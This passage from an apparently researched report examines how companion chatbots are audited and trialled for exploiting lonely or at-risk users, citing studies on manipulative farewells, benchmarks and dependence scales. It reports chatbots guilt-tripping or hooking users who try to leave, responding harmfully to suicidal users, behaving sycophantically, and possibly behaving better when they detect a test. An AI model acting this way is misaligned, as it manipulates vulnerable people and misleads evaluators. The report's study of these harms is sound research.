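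Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The figure ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, so a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. This matters for a claim of exploitation because it suggests that a workable alternative exists. The manipulation appeared after only four messages, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

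De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies keep people chatting, in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, sent a farewell as instructed, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
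|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physically holding the user back, in role-play | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

(The remaining tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies and was not part of the experiment. The shares add to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

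The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," was one of the mildest. People who received it stayed mainly out of curiosity. The pushier replies provoked anger, and angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words, often to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement under any of the replies. These explanations rest on how people rated their own feelings afterwards, but their messages are consistent with them. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one person who told a chatbot that had begged them to stay, "You have been more than enough."

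Another experiment found that the curiosity hook worked equally well after five-minute and 15-minute conversations. In a further experiment, people read one of the replies and said whether they would stop using such an app. The clingy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did, but the curiosity hook did not. This is worrying for companies that choose designs by A/B test, because the reply that kept people longest was also one they hardly minded.

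The gain was still small, at about 80 seconds for the most effective reply. The participants were also in a paid study and left when the researchers told them they could, which is different from leaving to go to bed or meet a friend. Above all, De Freitas and colleagues did not compare vulnerable people with others, in the apps or in the experiment. They showed that the apps try to delay people and that this works on adults in general. A paired audit could add this comparison by having half of the invented users mention, before saying goodbye, that they have nobody else to talk to.

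### Benchmarks for companion behaviour

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tests that researchers use to compare models. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one from real messages to ChatGPT. They searched a public collection of 3.2 million conversations for casual messages that had drawn replies encouraging attachment or dependence. Only 322 passed their filters, so they added 647 by having language models rewrite other real messages to make such replies more likely. They checked each model's replies for nine behaviours, including flattery, claims to have feelings, offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company, and *engagement hooks*, which prolong a conversation or invite the user back beyond what the user asked for.

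Across the 26 models, the rate of unwanted behaviour ranged from 13.8% of checks (Grok-4.7) to 67.3% (Grok-3). Those two models came out 19 months apart, so an audit can become outdated quickly. The figures are useful for comparing models and spotting changes between versions. They do not estimate how often users encounter the behaviour, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that tend to provoke it.

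The benchmark is least reliable at measuring engagement hooks, the behaviour that matters most here. Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the relevant replies, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. In a small check, two people agreed on 95% of replies, Claude agreed with them on 82.5%, and GPT-5.4 on only 57.5%. In 14 of 36 comparisons, slightly rewording the user's message changed whether Claude found a hook. Part of the problem is that the definition of a hook includes "I'm always here for you", which may encourage dependence but which a good friend might also say. The overall ranking of models hardly changed with the scorer, so the benchmark can still be used to compare models, even though it doesn't establish how common hooks are.

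In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous situation, in which the user is suicidal. Working for Singapore's media regulator with the research group FAR.AI, they created six fictional people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. A language model played each of them in 20-turn conversations, either as having suicidal thoughts or as planning to act on them. The researchers collected 960 conversations with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. GPT-5.4 then counted the chatbots' harmful behaviours, such as confirming the user's hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

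The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0 for the general assistants. Recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. With the teenage characters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours and general assistants 4.2.

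This is strong evidence that some products respond badly to people in crisis, and weaker evidence that engagement optimisation is the reason. Companion apps differ from general assistants in their underlying models, personas and safety training, and Liao and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes with their data. They also did not include a matched user who was not in crisis, so an app that agrees enthusiastically with everything would score very badly even if it treated all users the same. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not check whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly.

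The two benchmarks can also rank the same models in opposite orders. In conversations about a suicidal crisis, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed at least five harmful behaviours 35.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Grok 4.3. On the tests by Huang and colleagues, Gemini did worse, failing 58.5% of checks compared with Grok's 37.8%. A model can handle emergencies fairly well and still encourage attachment in ordinary conversations, so a regulator who relied on one score would miss part of the problem.

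Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens also covered age detection and alerts to parents. A benchmark that sends messages straight to the model would not detect failures in either, and a child can be at risk if an alert never arrives, even when the chatbot's reply is good.

### Invented teenagers and recognisable tests

A language model playing a 14-year-old may be more articulate than a real teenager, disclose problems sooner and stay on the subject longer. In the farewell study, GPT-4o played the user with instructions to ask follow-up questions that encouraged engaging replies, so the apps were tested only with an unusually attentive user. Simulated users have also proved unreliable elsewhere. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted individual people's preferences poorly.

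Using real messages helps, but not yet for children. The collection that Huang and colleagues used excludes conversations identified as coming from minors, for good privacy reasons. Investigators could ask teenagers to write the test messages, or to correct a language model's attempts, without asking them to disclose anything about themselves. They could then repeat part of the audit with the teenagers' wording. If the results changed, the audit with simulated messages would be a poor guide.

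A chatbot may also respond differently when a message looks like a test. Its training data may include published benchmarks, and a sentence about loneliness inserted into a question about phone plans may look artificial. If the chatbot behaves better when tested, the app will look safer than it is. Huang and colleagues asked seven people to pick the real message from pairs of real and rewritten ones. They were right only 29% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. People who are wrong that consistently have noticed some difference and misread it, though the researchers took the result as a sign that nobody could tell the messages apart. A model might use the same difference to identify the rewritten messages correctly.

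Keeping some tests secret partly protects against models learning the answers to published ones. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but held back 229 longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra, both released that September, ranked first and second on both the public messages and the secret conversations, so they had probably not just learned the published answers. Secret tests would not catch a model that recognises tests in general. A company can check for that by scoring a sample of real conversations with the same definitions and seeing whether the harmful behaviours are more common there than in the audit.

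### Accounts that run for weeks

Most of these tests score one reply or one short conversation, but an adaptive agent may change its behaviour as it learns about the user. Huang and colleagues continued some of their conversations with a simulated user. Within the next three exchanges, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 45.9% of the conversations where the first reply had not shown it, and reappeared in 82.4% of those where it had.

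A product can also behave differently on older accounts than on new ones. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT's alerts to parents worked on older accounts but not on new ones, so an audit that used only one kind of account would have reached the wrong conclusion about the alerts.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, took a step towards longer tests. They followed a script through five companion apps, first as new users, then as users exploring the free features, and finally as paying subscribers. They also left each app alone for four hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, then reopened it and sent a message. Although 25 hours is still a short relationship, the tests uncovered features that a transcript would not contain. HiWaifu shows a pop-up inviting the user to chat with similar characters whenever they close a conversation. Linky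 has slot-machine games. Replika asks new users about their mental health before the first chat, so an auditor could include the sign of vulnerability in those answers.

A longer audit would run pairs of accounts for several weeks with memory switched on. The two users in a pair would have the same age, persona and subscription, and would chat at the same times about the same events, except that one would spend most evenings alone and the other would see friends. Once a week, each would send the same few test messages, such as a goodbye or a plan to spend the weekend offline. The auditor would record the replies and any notifications, discounts or new features each account received.

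If the app's replies to the lonely user have become more clinging by week six, the cause might be memory or an update to the app. The auditor can check by opening a new pair of accounts that week, one lonely and one sociable, and sending the same messages. An update would affect old and new accounts alike. If the gap between the lonely and the sociable user is 12 points in the old accounts and 4 in the new ones, the other 8 points come from the accumulated history. Where the app allows it, the auditor can also test a pair with memory switched off to see whether stored details are responsible.

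The weekly messages should be fixed, but the chats between them need some freedom, because a user who ignores every question would soon seem strange. That freedom lets the two conversations drift apart for reasons unrelated to loneliness, so one pair proves very little. Replies from the same account also resemble one another, which makes them less informative than replies from separate accounts. If *m* is the number of replies per account and *ρ* is the correlation between replies from the same account, then

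$$\text{effective sample} = \frac{\text{total replies}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Twenty accounts with 50 replies each give 1,000 replies. If replies within the same account have a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 replies are worth about 170 independent ones. Adding accounts is better than sending more messages from each, although this makes long audits expensive.

### From a bad reply to a harmed user

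*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. But manipulative replies can change decisions. In an experiment cited by Jiang and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective, and the odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so user ratings would not have revealed the problem.

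A paired audit will also miss exploitation by an app that treats everyone alike. The same curiosity hook may keep lonely users on the app much longer than others, because they have less to leave for. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment could have tested this if participants had filled in a loneliness questionnaire beforehand.

Audit results are still useful for estimating how many people receive a bad reply. Suppose the imaginary app's 50,000 at-risk users are all lonely, each have one conversation a day, and say goodbye in 12% of those conversations, near the lower end of what De Freitas and colleagues found. That makes 6,000 farewells a day. The engagement-optimised version answers 30% of them with a guilt trip and the neutral version 10%, so the design produces 1,200 extra guilt trips a day. Some recipients will laugh and close the app, but others may lose an hour's sleep, and finding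 out how many requires evidence from the users themselves.

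## Measuring use, dependence and harm

To find out whether a chatbot leaves people worse off, researchers have to measure separately how much people use it, whether they can stop, how strongly they feel they need it, and how the rest of their life is going. Many studies combine some of these measures. *Living with AI Companions* and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) both use the Chatbot Intensity Scale, which combines daily minutes with statements such as "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots". Respondents also rate how sorry they would be if the chatbots disappeared, but many people would be sorry to lose their local library without being dependent on it. If high scorers are unhappy, researchers can't tell from the score whether the time spent or the attachment contributed.

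### Use, and why time is not the harm

Time spent measures exposure, like the dose of a drug. If researchers counted long use as harm, every successful engagement-optimised design would be harmful by definition, and a study could not test whether such designs cause harm.

Total minutes also hide the pattern of use. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used one several times a day, and the others several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more over time. Session length did not distinguish the two groups, although current laws on companion chatbots focus on long sessions. Hardly any of the dependent group used chatbots for companionship, so session length could still be a useful sign of dependence in companion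 apps.

An hour of use at 3 a.m. probably takes away more sleep than an hour in the afternoon, so researchers can count messages sent between 1 and 5 a.m. in the user's time zone. They should compare each user with their own earlier nights, since some people work shifts and others open the app because they are already awake.

What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how often they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 American adults a year after recording their motives for using AI. People with stronger motives of any kind later reported more problematic use, defined as use that is hard to regulate and interferes with other parts of life. Using AI for emotional purposes, such as managing feelings, statistically accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for frequency of use. But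 the researchers measured purpose, frequency and problematic use in the same survey, and their problematic-use scale was designed partly to capture turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety. People who use AI to manage their feelings may therefore score higher on both emotional use and problematic use, which would inflate the 77%. Only seven participants scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases.

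### Whether people can stop

A failed attempt to cut down on AI use is better evidence of a problem than a long session. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses the AIDep-22 scale, which includes an item about trying to reduce AI use and never succeeding for long. Someone who disagrees with that item may have succeeded or may never have tried, so researchers should first ask whether people have tried to cut down, then whether they succeeded.

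Behaviour can also reveal a lack of control. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment that let some smartphone users limit their own future screen time. A person in full control has little reason to want such a limit, and even less reason to pay for one. Participants who could set limits used social media substantially less, and the paper estimates that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. Participants who were temporarily paid to cut down also used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use was partly habit.

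A researcher could offer adults a choice between a small payment and a daily cap on their chatbot use for three weeks, and vary the payment to see how much money they would give up for the cap. This is fairer than charging for the cap, because some people who want one can't afford it. Low demand would not prove that users are in control, though, because Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, and a lonely user may dread losing access.

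Researchers can then use logs to measure how often people override the caps they chose. *Towards an Active Role of Financial Institutions in Preventing Problem Gambling* lists similar signs, including hitting limits and reversing withdrawals, among the behaviours associated with harmful gambling. An equivalent for a companion app might be deleting the app and reinstalling it two days later.

### From counting symptoms to counting harms

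For years, gambling researchers used the PGSI to measure harm, although some of its questions are about behaviour, such as returning to win back losses. In *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021) argue that this confuses harm with addiction. Gambling can harm people who are not addicted, and a few people may become addicted before they have lost much. A clinical cut-off also divides people into the harmed and the unharmed, although most heavy gamblers probably experience both harm and benefit.

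The Short Gambling Harms Screen has ten yes-or-no questions about harms the respondent's gambling caused in the past year, from reduced savings to feeling like a failure. Its developers chose the ten from a checklist of 72 harms. *Affected Other Prevalence and Profiles* reports a correlation of 0.94 between scores on the screen and the full checklist, though some of that agreement is inevitable because the checklist includes the same ten harms.

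Mild harms can be better indicators of trouble than severe ones because they are more common. In a survey of Indigenous Australians that Browne and colleagues cite, 44.7% of problem gamblers reported arguments at home over gambling, compared with 0.9% of non-problem gamblers. Only 21.5% of problem gamblers reported a separation or divorce, so screening for that alone would have missed most of them.

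Critics object that the mildest items, such as reduced savings, may not be harms at all, since buying a season ticket also reduces savings. *Opportunity Costs or Not?* tries to settle the dispute by comparing these items with unquestioned harms. In reply to the critics, Browne and colleagues cite a study in which gamblers who scored zero had the same wellbeing as non-gamblers, while even a score of 1 was associated with lower wellbeing. Even a low score above zero therefore indicates lower wellbeing on average, though the reduced savings need not have caused it.

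A harm screen for chatbots would face the same objection, since "I spend less time on other hobbies" is true of anyone with a new hobby. Better items would cover being too tired to function the next day, missing school or failing an exam, being unable to pay a bill, losing touch with a friend, or feeling hopeless. Attribution is harder, because a tired teenager may not connect the tiredness with a chatbot. The Harm Questionnaire, another gambling screen, handles this by having respondents rate first how much of a problem something has been, then how far gambling was responsible. In a randomised trial, researchers need only the first rating, because the difference between the groups shows the design's effect. For children, they can also check attendance records and ask a parent.

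### Many mild harms or a few severe ones

Several gambling studies have found that most harms fall on low- and moderate-risk gamblers, because they far outnumber problem gamblers. Public health researchers call this the *prevention paradox*. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, reports the same pattern but adds that the worst harms, such as severe psychological distress, were most common among problem gamblers. *A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact* finds no consensus on whether people below the cut-off are likely to be harmed at all.

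Part of the difficulty is that even a small error rate produces many false cases in a large group. If 2% of the imaginary companion app's 950,000 other users wrongly reported a harm, they would add 19,000 false cases, nearly twice the 10,000 at-risk users who come to harm under the engagement-optimised version.

Counting cases also treats a lost night's sleep and a suicide attempt as equal. A *disability weight* corrects for this by rating how much a condition reduces someone's health, from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Multiplying the number of people by the weight and by the duration in years gives the number of healthy years lost. The engagement-optimised version harms an extra 4,000 at-risk users and 9,500 others. Suppose that each harm lasts three months, with an average weight of 0.10 for at-risk users and 0.02 for others:

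$$4{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 = 100 \qquad 9{,}500 \times 0.02 \times 0.25 = 47.5$$

The other users have 70% of the extra cases but only 32% of the lost healthy years. They would lose more healthy years than at-risk users only if harm to at-risk users were, on average, less than about 2.4 times as severe. The weights in this example are invented, and real ones depend on how bad people judge different conditions to be. Researchers also have to separate the effect of gambling, or of a chatbot, from the effect of depression a person already had. Even so, a rough weight is more informative than a label. As Browne and colleagues point out, an economist who knows that 2.7% of a population are "moderate-risk gamblers" still doesn't know how much those people suffer.

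### What bank records can show

Bank records don't depend on what people remember or will admit. In *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues used anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, covering up to 6.5 million British customers for up to seven years. They compared the share of money each person put into gambling with 31 outcomes. They measured monthly outcomes one month after the gambling, because money spent on gambling automatically leaves less for other things in the same month.

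A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of spending that went on gambling was associated with a 51.5% increase in payday loan use (from 0.97% to 1.47% of customers), after adjusting for age, gender and income. It was also associated with a 97.5% higher likelihood of missing a mortgage payment, 9% less social activity and 11.5% more nights awake, which the researchers inferred from purchases between 1 and 5 a.m. Among women aged 44, those who spent 30% of their money on gambling had a five-year death rate of 69 in 10,000, compared with 50 in 10,000 for those who didn't gamble.

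Muggleton and colleagues do not claim that gambling caused these outcomes. People already heading for debt or illness may gamble more. Looking a month ahead does little to rule this out, because heavy gambling tends to persist. Around half of the heaviest gamblers in one sample had been gambling heavily three years earlier. The records also omit cash bets.

Studying only people in difficulty can also make it impossible to tell how much a behaviour raises the risk of harm. *Gambling among indebted individuals* (Marionneau, Lahtinen and Nikkinen, 2023) used banking data on 23,231 Finns, including winnings as well as deposits. But all of them had applied to consolidate their debts, so the data cannot show how much gambling raises the risk of debt.

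For companion chatbots, bank records could show whether people who buy upgrades later miss bills. The records would not cover free use, which may include most use by children, and an app-store charge may not identify the app. Researchers would need users' permission to link payments to usage logs.

### When a few users account for most of the use

Gambling spending is very unequal. Among Lloyds customers who gambled electronically in 2018, the median spend was £125 and the mean was £1,345. *Socio-Demographic Factors, Gambling Behaviour, and the Level of Gambling Expenditure* found that spending in Finland was also highly concentrated, and that at-risk and problem gamblers accounted for most of the money spent by the highest-spending group.

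Loot box spending follows a similar pattern. For *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes*, Close and Lloyd pooled six surveys covering 7,767 loot box buyers. The roughly 5% who spent more than about $100 a month accounted for around half of all spending, and almost a third of these top spenders were problem gamblers. The researchers found no evidence that people who earned more spent more, which counts against the idea that games depend on wealthy enthusiasts for revenue. The figures come from what survey volunteers reported, not from company accounts.

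Researchers with a chatbot company's records could run the same analysis. They would add up each user's minutes and payments over, say, three months, rank the users and calculate the top 5%'s share. They would then use information from enrolment to check how many of those people were at risk before they started, and compare their payments with their income.

They must also choose whom to count. If only 40,000 of the imaginary app's million users ever pay, the top 5% of all users, or 50,000 people, would account for 100% of revenue. The top 5% of payers, or 2,000 people, might account for a third. Both figures would be correct, but readers couldn't interpret either without knowing which group it described.

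Concentration alone does not prove exploitation, because a few people also borrow most of a library's books. Suppose the heaviest 50,000 users account for half of the app's minutes, and 10,000 of them (20%) were at risk before they joined, compared with 5% of all users. This difference is a good reason to investigate, but lonely people might use any companion app more. If a comparable group on the neutral version also had 10,000 at-risk users among its heaviest 50,000, the design would not explain why they are over-represented. If it had only 4,000, the design probably accounts for the other 6,000. Concentration can also stay the same while harm rises, for instance if everyone's use doubles.

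### Scales for AI dependence

Researchers have developed many questionnaires on AI dependence since 2023. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, add a longer one. These four show the range:

| Scale | Items | Main content | Tested on |
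|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, loss of control, interference with life | 1,040 Taiwanese adults |
| Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale | 5 | Perceived need and reliance | 528 university students |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood, negative effects | Chinese college students |
| AI dependence scale adapted from smartphone research | 5 | Core symptoms of smartphone addiction, reworded for AI | 3,843 Chinese adolescents |

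Most of these tests concern whether answers to the items rise and fall together. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* reports that widely used scales score between 0.87 and 0.92 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1. But five versions of the same question would also score highly, whatever they measured. The review calls for more evidence that high scores predict later problems and that scores change when a person's condition does. It also calls for more tests of whether the same score means the same thing in different groups. If it doesn't, a difference between at-risk and other users in the effect on dependence could reflect only how they read the questions.

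The items don't always match a scale's name, either. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, examined 37 studies and found items borrowed from scales for smartphones, social media and even fast food. The five-item scale in the second row of the table draws on fears of becoming obsolete and the need to keep an up-to-date image, so a high score might partly reflect worry about one's career. In another study, a single score combined difficulty stopping with agreement with statements such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend".

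Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object that researchers are relabelling enthusiasm or habit as addiction. They argue that the word requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that existing studies do not provide it. Vasiliu adds that the reasoning may be circular, because a scale built from addiction criteria will produce results that resemble addiction. Loose labels can also cover too many users to be much help in finding those in trouble. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites survey findings that more than 76% of regular users showed mild to moderate problematic use.

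The scales may also miss people who feel dependent. In the study by Milton and colleagues, the 74 young adults who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the items on dependence scales, including "I rely too much on AI chatbots". They described handing over decisions and schoolwork, and feeling their own abilities fade. Some of them may have been using "dependent" loosely, but a scale modelled on drug addiction would detect that kind of loss poorly.

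Evidence on minors is thinner. Vasiliu describes a study of Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in which 17% met the researchers' definition of AI dependence at first and 24% a semester later. The researchers had adapted their five items from smartphone research, so these figures are not rates of a diagnosed condition. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* took more care with wording, adapting items about craving from a scale for close relationships, having five experts review them and piloting them. These steps make it more likely that teenagers understand the questions, but do not establish that high scorers come to harm. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) uses an international survey of schoolchildren to question the practice of classifying them by a single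 total score.

A single score can hide differences between the items it combines, as loot box research shows. In *Measuring loot box consumption and negative consequences*, Forsström, Chahin and colleagues (2022) tested a Swedish version of the Risky Loot Box Index on 195 customers of a gambling site. The items fell into two groups, one about time and one about buying. The buying items were weakly correlated with problem gambling (0.20), and the time items showed no significant link. But the time items were much more closely related than the buying items to agreement with the statement "My Loot Box use has caused me problems" (0.85 against 0.56). A researcher who judged the index only by its link with gambling might have discarded the items that best reflected people's own complaints. Chatbot researchers can avoid this by reporting loss of control, attachment and interference with life separately.

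### Self-reports against logs

People report their own use poorly. Muggleton and colleagues cite evidence that people with gambling disorders cannot reliably report what they spend. If at-risk chatbot users are less accurate than others, their errors will distort the measured differential effect. Suppose the engagement-optimised version raises daily use from 60 minutes to 90 among at-risk users and from 30 to 40 among others, a differential effect of 20 minutes. If at-risk users report only two-thirds of their time while others report theirs correctly, at-risk use appears to rise from 40 to 60 minutes, and the measured differential effect is only 10 minutes.

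Logs avoid this error but have others. An app left open may count as use, and siblings may share an account. A company's logs also omit rival apps, so a user who moves to a competitor will appear to have recovered. With the user's permission, recording screen time on the phone itself would capture some of the use of rival apps.

Logs don't record whether a person wanted to keep talking or how they felt the next morning. Comparing intended with actual use, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, therefore requires both logs and users' own reports. Researchers should ask about enjoyment separately from the urge to continue, since a person can feel one without the other.

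### A minimum set of measures

A study of whether an engagement-optimised chatbot harms at-risk users should record at least the following:

| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Use | Logged minutes, number of sessions, messages between 1 and 5 a.m., payments as a share of income or pocket money, and whether conversations are practical or emotional |
| Control | Intended and actual time, attempts to cut down and their results, and how often users override limits they chose |
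| Dependence | A short scale, with attachment, distress without access and interference with life reported separately |
| Harm | Sleep, school or work, money, relationships and mental health, each with its severity and duration |
| Benefit | Enjoyment, comfort, practical help, learning, and any new contact with friends or professional support |

Researchers should ask everyone the same questions at enrolment and at each later stage. They should choose one main outcome in advance, because with so many measures, a few will probably show a difference by chance. General wellbeing is useful because it can improve or worsen. *The Rise of AI Companions* measures it with six items covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Researchers should also make the answers to each item available separately, since a companion might relieve loneliness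 while weakening a person's sense of belonging.

Benefits should be compared between designs, just as harms are. Suppose that 30% of the imaginary app's at-risk users gain something important from the engagement-optimised version, and 28% would gain it from the neutral one. The company could truthfully advertise that the engagement-optimised version helps more at-risk users than the 20% it harms. But moving at-risk users to the neutral version would spare eight in every hundred from harm, while two would lose a benefit.

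## Randomised experiments with users

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups should start out alike in age, loneliness and other traits, including those nobody measured. If one group later fares worse, and the difference is too large to be luck, the assignment probably caused it. An audit cannot show this because it tests the chatbot rather than its users. Gausen (2025) argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that influence depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the setting as well as the message, and calls randomised trials the gold standard for measuring it.

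Researchers have run several trials of chatbot use, most lasting two to four weeks. The results appear to conflict, largely because the trials compared different things. In one trial, people who confided in an AI became lonelier. In another, the chatbot's manner made no difference to wellbeing, and in a third, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did.

### Three comparisons that answer different questions

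Researchers can randomly assign users to different versions of the same agent, such as a warm one and a cool one. Every group uses a chatbot, so a difference between the groups comes from the agent's design and not from chatbot use itself. Showing exploitation requires this comparison.

Researchers can instead ask some users to stop using the product. Such an abstention trial shows whether people are better or worse off with the product than without it, but not which feature is responsible.

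A trial can also give every group a daily activity, such as texting a chatbot, texting a stranger or keeping a diary. This shows whether the chatbot does as much good as the alternatives. It also helps rule out the possibility that any daily routine would have had the same effect.

These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same product. For the imaginary companion app, a trial comparing versions of the app would show that the engagement-optimised design harms at-risk users, while a large enough abstention trial would show that giving up the app leaves them slightly worse off.

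### A chatbot with a dial for warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial so far comparing versions of a chatbot. The team, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship through behaviour such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing an interest in the user.

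The researchers varied the warmth of the replies by changing the internal processing of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. A *steering vector* is another list that researchers add to these numbers, partway through the model, to push its replies in a chosen direction. They multiply the vector by a number, λ, to control the direction and strength of the push. Each participant used one of five versions, from λ = −1 (the coldest and most formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (the warmest).

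Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to depart from them. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, with requests such as "act more like a tool", models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. This matters because a participant who gets a cold chatbot to be friendly has in effect switched experimental groups.

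The dial changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth, so the trial tested the two together. Over a slightly wider range than the trial used, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the cold end to 88.6% at the warm end.

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in an addiction the wanting can persist while the liking fades. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation to rate from 0 to 100 how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting once a week, by asking how much people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

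After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown fonder of the others. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster the more relationship-seeking the version was. Over the month, it was 6 points higher among people who used relationship-seeking versions, who also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

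Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Some sadness at that point is little cause for alarm, since 93% said they enjoyed the study. But participants also came to feel less understood by the AI over the same weeks, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions, which we would not expect if they were forming a deeper friendship with it.

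Users' liking for the chatbot and their attachment to it both peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting. A company that kept adding warmth as long as users found the chatbot more engaging would therefore tend to stop near the level that also produced the most attachment. The researchers also scored 100 models from various developers and placed the median 2025 release at about 0.28.

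After four weeks, however, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or to social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any average effect was very small.

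An average across ordinary adults can still hide harm to a few of them. If 5% of the participants were at risk, as in the imaginary app, only about 40 at-risk people used a relationship-seeking version and about 40 used a relationship-avoiding one, which is too few to reveal even a large effect on them.

The trial also randomly assigned what people talked about. Those who discussed their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated UK policy. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made no difference to health.

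A further 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. One session had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship, so the increase in the main trial seems to depend on repeated sessions. At the end of each study, participants could say goodbye to the AI before it was shut down, which took a little more of their time. In the month-long trial 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and someone who signs up for a month of daily chats may already be more inclined to say goodbye.

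### What the 23% means

Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking and end-of-week sadness had risen or fallen over the month, which put everyone into one of four groups:

| | Sadness rising | Sadness falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% as showing signals of "dependency formation", since these people seemed to want the AI more while liking it less. To express how much the design contributed, they used the *number needed to harm* (NNH), the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to be affected:

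$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk if exposed} - \text{risk if not exposed}}$$

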